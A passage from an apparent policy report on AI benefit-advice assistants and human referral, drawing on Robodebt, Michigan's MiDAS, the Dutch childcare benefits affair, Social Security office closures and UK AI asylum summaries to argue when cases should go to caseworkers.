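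In one case from the later litigation, a woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but lost her Medicaid and then her SNAP benefits. An assistant that is asked about a missed renewal should refer the person to someone who can reopen the case.

The study cannot isolate the effect of losing a caseworker, because the new system was also stricter about mistakes on forms and nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing by early 2009. A better-run call centre might have done much less harm.

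### What happened when Social Security offices closed

Office closures are a cleaner test of what happens when help is harder to reach. Field offices of the US Social Security Administration help people apply for disability benefits, but other officials make the medical decisions. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied 118 closures since 2000 by comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. This avoids a comparison with areas that were never likely to lose an office.

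After the closures, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The effect lasted for at least two years. A typical area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter, so nearly 80% of the lost applications would have succeeded, compared with about 57% of applications in the comparison areas. The closures therefore mainly discouraged people who were entitled to help.

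| Applicants | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Refused, with no later award | 5% |
| Refused at first, then awarded on appeal | 34% |
| Awarded at first, recovery possible | 17% |
| Awarded at first, recovery not expected | 3% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| Finished high school | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |

The largest fall was among people whose claims would have succeeded only on appeal. Their entitlement was harder to establish, so they probably had the most to gain from someone who could help them put the evidence together. An assistant can explain the general rules to such a person, but should also refer them to a caseworker who can help with the medical records. Online applications rose by 14% after a closure, but only about one in thirteen applications had been made online before, so the increase replaced few of those lost. Many claimants could not apply online in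 those years, so the effect of a closure might be smaller today.

Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall to congestion at neighbouring offices, 4% to driving distance and the rest to other difficulties of switching office. Walk-in waits there rose by about five minutes and processing times by more than three days. Applications and awards also fell, by 4.6% and 9.3%, in the areas that the neighbouring offices already served.

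### How many people complete a referral

Many people who are referred to an advice line never call it, even when it has capacity. In a randomised trial at two Philadelphia emergency departments, reported by ReachMD, staff gave some patients a paper flyer about help with public benefits. Others received four automated text messages over two weeks with a benefits adviser's number. All were eligible for at least one programme. Within 14 days, 25% of the text group had contacted an adviser, compared with none of the flyer group.

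Both are cold referrals, so reminders can make a large difference and cost little. But three-quarters of the people who got reminders still did not make contact. If the vulnerable user in the cost model had a 75% chance of never getting help, instead of 50%, the threshold for answering would fall from 55% to 37%. At that confidence the assistant would usually be wrong, which strengthens the case for adding a partial answer to the referral. However, someone who has just asked about a benefit is probably more likely to follow up than a patient leaving hospital, and some of the patients may have rung later.

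More personal help gets more people to a service. A Canadian trial with 326 patients compared continuing support from a navigator, who helps people find and use local services, with referral to a free information service. Patient Care Online's *Relationship-Based Navigation Improves Resource Access in Primary Care Trial* (2026) reports that 50.3% of patients with a navigator had reached a service they needed within three months, a higher share than among those referred to the information service. About half had not, which is far worse than the 5% failure rate the cost model assumes for a warm handover. The comparison is loose because a navigator's patient still has to reach an outside service.

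The help may not have to be face to face. In *Comparison of clinic-based assistance versus a centralized call center*, Mahmud, Brown and Wong randomly assigned 535 patients to get help at a clinic or from a call centre. The clinic group reported an average of 0.08 more unmet needs than the call-centre group after two months, and 0.42 more after five. Both differences could be due to chance, and 39% of patients completed neither follow-up survey. Those patients may also be the ones who never reached any help, so the trial could have missed the people for whom the choice mattered most.

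## The Robodebt inquiry: debts raised without the facts and without a caseworker

Indiana replaced its caseworkers with call centres, and the officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme hoped to avoid most phone calls as well. Robodebt is the common name for the Income Compliance Program, which calculated some people's welfare debts from averaged tax data. It ran under several names from early 2015 until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Information Age reports that about 526,000 people received debt notices.

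The software's central flaw was that when it lacked the one fact that settled a case, as it often did, it assumed an answer instead of abstaining and left the person to prove that answer wrong. An advice assistant can have the same flaw, although it only answers questions, whereas the software used a fixed rule, with no language model, to decide what people owed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview of the scheme, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a chapter-by-chapter summary of the findings.

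### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. Employers reported earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

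Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so the averaged income is

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The person truthfully declared no income while on benefit, but the department's figure shows A$1,000 in every benefit fortnight.

Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented). The person had no income and was entitled to all A$600, but an income of A$1,000 would have reduced that to A$200, so the department would claim an overpayment of A$400 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, would raise the bill to A$5,720. The person actually owes nothing, and both they and their employer reported everything correctly.

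Averaging gives the right answer if earnings were steady throughout the period. Before Robodebt, officials used it fairly rarely, usually when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. Averaging can also miss a real debt. At the same rates, someone who was on benefit all year, earned A$400 every other fortnight and declared none of it would owe A$100 for each of those 13 fortnights. But their average income is A$200 a fortnight, so averaging shows no debt.

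The department knew about the problem before the scheme began. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts it calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department uses a debt notice to demand an exact sum.

The missing fact was when the person earned the money. As with the pensioner's other income in the winter fuel question, nobody could have found it by checking the supplied figure more carefully.

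### What automation removed

The department had compared its records with tax data for years. What changed was how it followed up a discrepancy.

| | Before Robodebt | Online scheme, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year, with the strongest signs of overpayment | Hundreds of thousands, going back about five years |
| Who looked for the facts | A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required details from the employer | The person had to go online and explain the discrepancy |
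| Meaning of the employer's total | A reason to investigate | Enough to raise a debt unless the person disproved it |
| If the person did not respond | The officer could still get payment details from the employer | The software averaged the total and raised any debt that resulted |

In September 2016, after a trial with around 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many cases in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

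A discrepancy does not always mean an overpayment, and the Commission thought that officers had probably already found most of the money by reviewing the strongest cases each year. The planners nevertheless assumed that so many discrepancies must mean a great deal of undetected debt. In selective prediction terms, the department greatly increased its coverage by moving on to weaker cases, and it removed the checks at the same time, although weaker cases should need more checking.

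The department could raise a debt against someone who did not reply to its letters. In pilots with 2,600 recipients in 2015, about 60% did not respond, far more than the scheme's budget had assumed. Later letters went to the postal address or online account in the department's records, which former claimants might have stopped using years before. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process. Some of them first heard about the debt from a debt collector.

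A truthful reply could be just as harmful. In its letter, the department told people to check the employer's name and their total earnings, and many confirmed both because they were right. The department then averaged the total without warning them. The person in the example could confirm that they had earned A$26,000 and receive a bill for A$5,720. The department should have asked what they earned in each fortnight, because their entitlement under the law depended on that figure.

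To dispute the figure, people needed payslips from up to five years earlier. When the scheme started, the department advised claimants on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had claimed benefits. The department could legally demand the records from employers, and its officers had done so under the old process.

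The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount. One sentence, such as "We have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year", would have shown many people the mistake.

The department also reported that about 80% of the letters it sent from July to December 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate. Neither figure measures errors, because the 80% includes averaged debts, many of which were probably wrong, and the 20% includes people who answered a query and owed nothing. To find the error rate, the department would have had to recalculate a sample of the debts from payslips.

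### Keeping people away from staff

The Commission found that department staff, drawing on "behavioural insights", left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Managers told compliance officers to send people who did get through back to the website, so claimants who had reached a human got a cold referral to the software that was causing the problem.

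In Canada and Missouri, people could not reach staff because the lines were overloaded. The Australian department deliberately made its staff hard to reach, because the savings it had promised depended on keeping staff out of the process. It consulted no outside welfare groups, and many of the people it wrote to had neither the equipment nor the skills to use an online system.

Nobody had tested the website's screens with recipients before the full launch. The site sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted earnings twice when an employer's name was written in two different ways. People had trouble uploading documents, and sometimes the whole site went down. The department's own officers struggled with it too.

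The online process failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries. Some staff told the Commission that they had too little training, feared giving people wrong advice about their rights, and felt unable to help callers who talked of suicide. A claimant might now reach a person, but that person was less able to help than the compliance officers in the old process had been.

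In early 2017 the department also added a manual step before the system could average someone's income, but in each of the three financial years from 2017–18, between about 52% and 66% of debts still involved averaging. Adding a staff member achieves little if they have the same annual total and apply the same rule as the software. Staff needed the authority to contact the employer, or to close the case when the evidence was missing.

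The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion over the life of the scheme, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind down. That is a net loss of A$565 million, not counting the compensation that a court approved in 2026.

### People the department should have protected

The department tried to treat vulnerable people differently. Staff could put a vulnerability indicator on a person's file, and some people whose files had one received a different letter and an offer of help from staff. The Commission called the indicators "a hopelessly inadequate means" of protecting people.

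Some of the gaps came from policy, because officials decided that the indicators for released prisoners and for people with significant caring responsibilities were not relevant to debt reviews. A carer with little free time, or someone whose payslips had disappeared while they were in prison, would probably have found it especially hard to prove their past earnings.

For at least part of the scheme, the department offered help from staff only to people with a current indicator, not to those whose file showed only an earlier one. Indicators could expire automatically. Many of the letters concerned benefits from years before, and people who had since stopped claiming had little reason to tell the department that they were still ill.

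The department could also fail to act on what it knew. In September 2015 it learned that a recipient, Mr Cauzzo, had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The Commission found that his file should have had an indicator. He later died by suicide. After an internal investigation, the minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Mr Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". AAP News reports that the Commission found the letter misleading.

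The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. It was confident that there were other such deaths, although Services Australia could not say how many and the Commission accepted that nobody could count them reliably. By July 2017 the minister knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

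Four of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's recommendations deal with these failures:

- If a process is meant to exclude a group, the agency should write down the criteria and, where technically possible, build them into the system's specification.
- Staff should record anything that affects a person's ability to deal with a debt review, whatever kind of payment the person receives.
- An indicator should never expire automatically. Staff should contact the person first, and remove it only if they or other evidence confirm that the difficulty has ended.
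- Before starting a compliance programme, the agency should work out which vulnerable people it will affect and how staff will deal with them, and consult groups that represent them.

The Commission also called for more face-to-face help, more social workers and better ways of referring people to them. These measures matter because an indicator can protect people only if a caseworker is available to act on it.

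An advice service could apply the same rules to what users disclose, such as being unable to read long letters. But even perfect indicators of vulnerability would have left everyone else exposed to false debts. A safer default, such as raising no debt until someone had seen evidence of fortnightly earnings, would have protected them as well as the vulnerable people the department had failed to identify.

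### Warnings and the court ruling

In late 2014, before the plan began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing in February 2015 told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission found that this was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the proposal's history.

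Frontline staff noticed the flaw as well. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, and the Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. By then the main body for Australian welfare charities had written to the minister about the inaccurate debts, the penalty and the lack of help from staff.

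Some claimants appealed to a tribunal and won. In one case, on 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and told the department to recalculate the person's debt from fortnightly salary records. The department did not appeal. It took steps to correct the debts of people who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants couldn't use them.

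An advice service could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. When a caseworker finds that an assistant has given someone a wrong answer, other people have probably received it too. The service should correct the cause and, if it can, contact those people.

Oversight failed as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017, and the two departments misled his office about the legal advice. His April report criticised technical problems but accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 a law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

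The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the beginning of 2017. According to the Australian Government's response to the inquiry, the online scheme had carried out 220,439 reviews before then, and its two successors carried out 928,751. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place after the unfairness had become obvious.

Averaging ended after two court challenges. In February 2019 Ms Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt when income had varied, so the department used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the second challenge in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without evidence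 of steady income over the same period. The government settled with Amato in November, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

### Why a confidence threshold would not have been enough

If the department had used Chow's rule to decide which cases to send to a compliance officer, the result would have depended on whose losses it counted. If a manual review costs A$100 and a wrong debt costs the department A$50 in complaint handling, the department should never review a case, because the review costs more than the error. But if it also counts the A$5,720 that the person in the example stands to lose, an error costs A$5,770, and the department should skip the review only when it is more than 98.3% confident. An agency that sets its threshold by counting only its own costs will therefore set it too low for the people it serves.

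Even a high confidence threshold would not have made the scheme lawful. The law required evidence of what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight. A model trained on past cases could not supply that evidence, even if it predicted who owed money correctly 99% of the time. When a decision needs a certain kind of evidence, the system should abstain until someone supplies it, however confident the model is.

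Accuracy tests could also have missed the problem if staff had marked the test cases by the department's own rules. The Ombudsman made a similar mistake by judging the debts against the information the department had, when the important information was missing.

An advice assistant that answered Australians' questions from official pages in 2017 could have been misled in the same way. The departments publicly insisted that the scheme was lawful, so the assistant would probably have told people that an averaged debt was valid and explained how to pay it. Neither low confidence nor missing guidance would have triggered a referral, because the official position was clear, even though it was wrong.

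Two of the other triggers, disputing a debt and wanting to appeal, would have worked if the assistant had referred users to a caseworker outside the department. A departmental caseworker would have been following the same policy, whereas outside critics, including legal services, welfare charities and tribunal members, had already identified its flaws. The Commission recommended that the government take the public value of such work into account when funding legal aid and community legal centres, and consider a dedicated phone line for advocates to reach the benefits agency.

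The Commission also said that the agency should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law explicitly allows it to. Like EE's 30-day hold, this would make waiting for an adviser less harmful.

### Refunds, compensation and reform

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly A$1,960 each on average. It also wrote off A$1.75 billion in unpaid debts. In 2022 people received about A$112 million from the settlement of a class action over the scheme. According to SBS, that settlement was reached before the Royal Commission uncovered its evidence.

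An appeal led to a second settlement in 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the government would pay A$475 million in compensation if the Federal Court agreed. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be A$3,800. Legal and administrative costs of up to A$73.5 million could bring the total to A$548.5 million.

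The compensation payments could have affected people's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the government's plan to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the bill in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) cleared Morrison, who had gone on to become prime minister, but found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, welcomed the findings but said many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm done.

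The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit the systems that make them. It said people should have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, and agencies should explain in plain language on their websites how the automation works and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Anyone who had seen the averaging rule could have tried it on the A$26,000 example and found the error within minutes. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

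Compensation is taking longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says people who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027. Payments based on an individual assessment are not due to start until mid-2028.

Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive compensation. Services Australia sent notices about this by post, email, text message or through people's online government accounts. Someone who had moved house or stopped checking their account could miss the notice, and therefore the compensation, for the same reason they had missed the original letter.

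## Other inquiries: how far human review caught errors in Michigan, the Netherlands and UK asylum work

Australia's welfare department took compliance officers out of most debt reviews. The manual step it added later helped little, because staff worked from the same annual totals as the software. Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain kept humans involved in at least some cases, so they are a better test of whether passing a case to a person makes it safe. Although none of these systems advised the public, a caseworker who takes over from an advice assistant has the same job as the officials who worked with them, which is to notice what the software got wrong or what information it lacked.

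### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. When a claimant's report didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could infer fraud if no reply came. Government Technology reports that MiDAS operated without human backup until August 2015, on cases that went back as far as 2007. Someone could therefore be questioned about a job they had left six years earlier. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars. The audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

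One of the errors was the same as in Robodebt. The agency averaged wages over a quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through could appear to have worked while on benefit. Michigan went further than Australia by treating such mismatches as fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a wage record that suggests an overpayment can't show whether the person meant to deceive anyone.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud penalty from this period that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total.

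| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

A higher figure of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the 85% does not mean that 85% of these people owed nothing. The state had still penalised them for dishonesty without enough evidence.

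Investigators appear to have halved the error rate, but the review cannot establish this because the state did not assign cases to them at random. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out every claimant an investigator cleared. Suppose that 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were false alarms, and that investigators upheld all 15 sound ones. To end up with 44% of their findings wrong, they would have had to clear about 73 of the false alarms and miss 12. But if the computer sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, they might have cleared hardly anyone. In either case, nearly half of the investigators' fraud findings were wrong.

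The agency gave reasons for these errors partway through the review, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part and reversed 6,872 of them.

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| Staff reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
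| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing sent the case back | 0.5% |

If the cases that relied on averaging had all been sound, the reversal rate would have been 13% instead of 47.5%. So most of the errors that staff missed came from a rule that both they and the computer applied. Reading each file more carefully would not have helped much, because the file contained only the quarterly total. Reviewers upheld these findings only when an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not cooperate. Some findings were therefore reversed for lack of evidence, which does not show that the claimant was innocent.

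The agency said that from August 2015 only trained staff decided fraud cases. Some people involved in the process doubted this, including a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, who told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding cases automatically. Outsiders can't easily verify a policy of human review if the agency publishes nothing about how long staff spend on each case or how often they overrule the computer.

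The agency agreed in a federal lawsuit to make its reforms binding, according to its announcement *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action for damages. It had already refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, but the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) shows that about 500 people had yet to claim their refunds.

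### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards childcare and expects them to pay part of the cost. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

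Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the Dutch tax office had used a risk model since 2013 to score applications for the benefit, and that one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without being given reasons for the scores. An official in that position knows that a family is under suspicion but not what to check, and may treat the score itself as evidence.

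NL Times (2020) reports that the Dutch tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, and regarded dual nationality as suspicious. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons, so they could not tell which document or payment to correct.

The repayment rule then turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents pay €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, leaving them €200 short. Under a proportionate rule, they might owe a few hundred euros or less. The tax office demanded back the whole benefit, so they would owe €10,000.

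Even careful human review could not fix this. An official who checked the family's bank statements would correctly find €200 missing and confirm a debt 50 times that amount. A judge who accepted the all-or-nothing rule would uphold the debt on appeal.

The harm therefore had several causes. The model influenced which families were scrutinized, and its use of nationality made that selection unfair. Staff treated errors as fraud and withheld their reasons. Families had to repay the full amount because of the law and how officials and courts applied it, which began years before the model was used. The tax office would still have ruined families if the model had been perfectly fair, though a different mix of them. A proportionate repayment rule would not have stopped the model from discriminating, but a family it wrongly singled out would have had much less to lose.

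Two parliamentary inquiries also blamed many parts of the state. The first found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (Dutch News, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The second examined fraud policy across social security. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), concluded that lawmakers had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect people. It also found that agencies had made the damage worse by sharing risk scores with no proper basis. An official who receives an unfounded score from another agency may mistake it for independent confirmation.

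The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place. Its recommendations included a right to personal contact with the government, a national network to help people with social and legal problems, and easier access to subsidised legal aid.

### AI summaries in UK asylum cases

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has given its asylum staff two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses claimants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. In pilots in 2024, the summaries cut the time staff spent reviewing a transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, and the search tool saved 37 minutes per case, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

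Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information. A later check of sampled decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that specialists have already screened, but the pilot did not test whether decision-makers would notice a bad one. The Home Office could have tested this with little effort by giving staff the rejected summaries in a training exercise and counting how many errors they caught.

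The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. An official who doubted a sentence might have had to search 50 pages. Of the 26 people who answered a survey, about 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only about 11 said it gave the right amount of information.

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, is the fullest account of how the tools have been used since. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but the report's main figures come from ministers' letters and freedom of information responses. The report found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July.

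That is 203 summaries out of an estimated 70,000. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, and that the estimate multiplies an average monthly caseload of 17,515 by four. If staff used the tool in a tenth of those cases, the 203 would be about 3% of all summaries.

Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed the first check. The experts then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed (15% of the original sample), according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standards differ. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary removed. Since the rollout, a summary has failed only if the experts think it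 is not useful for getting to know the case or score it low for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but that score cannot make it fail. The newer rates may therefore leave out some summaries that the pilot would have rejected.

If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate of confirmed failures would probably be between 10% and 20%. So a small sample can measure the error rate reasonably well, even at 0.3% of the total. But it protects almost nobody, because if 15% of 70,000 summaries were bad, the experts would have caught only 30 of about 10,000. Decision-makers would have to catch the rest. Illingworth reports that the inbox where they can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months, which suggests that they either seldom noticed errors or seldom reported them.

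The search tool gets even less scrutiny, because a minister confirmed in August that its testing had ended. Open Rights Group also points out that the tool writes new text instead of retrieving existing passages, so it can leave out facts that matter to a decision.

The Home Office said before the October report that officials remain in charge. A spokesperson responding to a critical legal opinion in March said, "AI will not decide asylum claims", according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament in April, the minister Alex Norris (2026) said the summary tool was an aid that staff could not use to decide a claim. Norris later pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence. That check matters, but it does not cover the accuracy of the summaries.

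Illingworth sees a conflict between saving 23 minutes on transcript review and promising that staff still read everything. The conflict may be smaller than that, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read a transcript faster, and officials returning to a case after a break may need only a reminder. But the pilot did not record how much of each transcript people read, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from skipped pages.

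Claimants could often spot a missing fact at once, but the Home Office does not tell them that it uses the tool, and they never see the summary. They can correct the interview record.

### What a human reviewer needs

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022. He argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe while shifting blame to frontline staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. The SNAP experiment supports the first part of his argument, since plausible wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on easy questions. The Michigan figures give some reason for optimism, because investigators may have stopped many false accusations that never appeared in the review,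 though what they could stop depended on their working conditions.

Reviewers need the original facts. Michigan's investigators needed weekly wages, and asylum officials need the transcript passage behind each sentence of a summary. When an advice assistant refers someone to a caseworker, its summary should link each point to the person's own words. The person should see the summary before the caseworker does, since they are the most likely to notice if it leaves out a second job or an appeal date.

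Some facts are not in the file, and a reviewer can get them only by talking to the person, so a referral that only sends the file to another reviewer would miss them. The 15% of Michigan reversals that followed contact with the claimant are direct evidence of this. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions they heard, and the agency noted that people often present facts at a hearing that it had not seen before. The 41% is not an error rate for all decisions, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

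Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the Home Office's main asylum units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. The target was for at least 75% of interviews and decisions to get one of the top two quality scores. Tuckett blamed a focus on productivity, rushed recruitment, short training and weak feedback, among other things. Officials in these units are also supposed to catch errors in the AI summaries. If managers respond to the 23-minute saving by giving each official more cases to decide, officials will lose the time they need for checking.

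Finally, a reviewer must be able to change the outcome without their employer losing money by it. The Dutch official who found a €200 shortfall needed the power to ask for only €200. In Michigan, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. The Dutch committee found that the money agencies recovered gave them a reason to look for fraud where none existed. An agency that gains from penalties may not welcome a caseworker who cancels many of them. This is another reason for an assistant to refer someone accused of fraud to an independent adviser as well as to the agency.

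## Surveys and interviews: whether vulnerable people are recognised and reach for help

Caseworkers can correct an assistant's mistakes only for people who get through to them. Under the cost model, a service that can offer few warm handovers should keep them mainly for vulnerable users, but it has to know who those users are. Users may say they are vulnerable, the agency may have a flag on their file, or software may infer it from what they write. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, uses all three methods, and each misses different people.

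### What people are willing to say

The Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2025) is the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on how the Department for Work and Pensions recognises people who need extra help. Neil Couling, a senior official, said that staff rely on people opening up, and that a problem often emerges only at the third or fourth contact because claimants don't trust the department at first. An assistant may have only one conversation with a claimant, so it may miss such problems.

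People have good reasons to keep quiet. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 10 users and 16 peer specialists from a mental health and addiction support organisation in New Jersey. Peer specialists are staff who have been through similar problems. The groups discussed comic strips in which a language model helps a specialist recommend benefits and local services.

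The specialists said that people often withhold or distort details such as their income, bank balance or criminal record. Participants also worried about what would happen to information on immigration status. One specialist said that some chat systems call the police automatically to avoid liability, which can endanger the person asking for help. Many of the details people hide determine whether they qualify for a benefit, so they may get a wrong answer, and the assistant will have no sign that anything is missing.

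Participants suggested ways to make disclosure easier. One said people can be more comfortable giving a range than an exact figure, and for many rules a range is enough. An assistant could ask "Is your total taxable income over £35,000?" and list what counts as taxable income. Another participant would accept storage for a short period but not for more than a year. GOV.UK Chat keeps its logs for 12 months, and it would be fair to tell users this before asking about anything sensitive.

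Some people cannot disclose anything in writing. Amnesty International interviewed a claimant with low literacy who could not open the letters DWP sent to their phone and said, "So I ring up." A text assistant cannot detect this difficulty in someone who never types into it.

### What the agency has on file

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Each claimant's record has an "additional support area" at the top, where staff can enter eight kinds of support need. Seven are specific: leaving care, service in the armed forces, a criminal record, homelessness or the risk of it, limited digital skills, difficulty with English, and drug or alcohol misuse. The eighth is "other", where staff record mental health problems.

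A flag can protect someone's income. Officials told the hearing that decision-makers should check for a flag before imposing a sanction, a cut in benefit for breaking a condition, and that they must meet a higher standard if the person has mental health difficulties. A flag can also spare people from explaining themselves repeatedly, which one MP said her constituents found so distressing that it could put them off contacting the department again.

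The categories leave gaps. In May 2025, MPs recommended adding victims of domestic abuse as a separate category, according to Healthcare Management's *MPs call for statutory duty to safeguard vulnerable DWP claimants*. For some other benefits, staff may have to use notes pinned to the file. In a Commons exchange reproduced in Lewis's *Safety of Vulnerable Claimants* (2025), the committee's chair, Debbie Abrahams, said its inquiry had found DWP's systems "very fragmented and a little too ad hoc".

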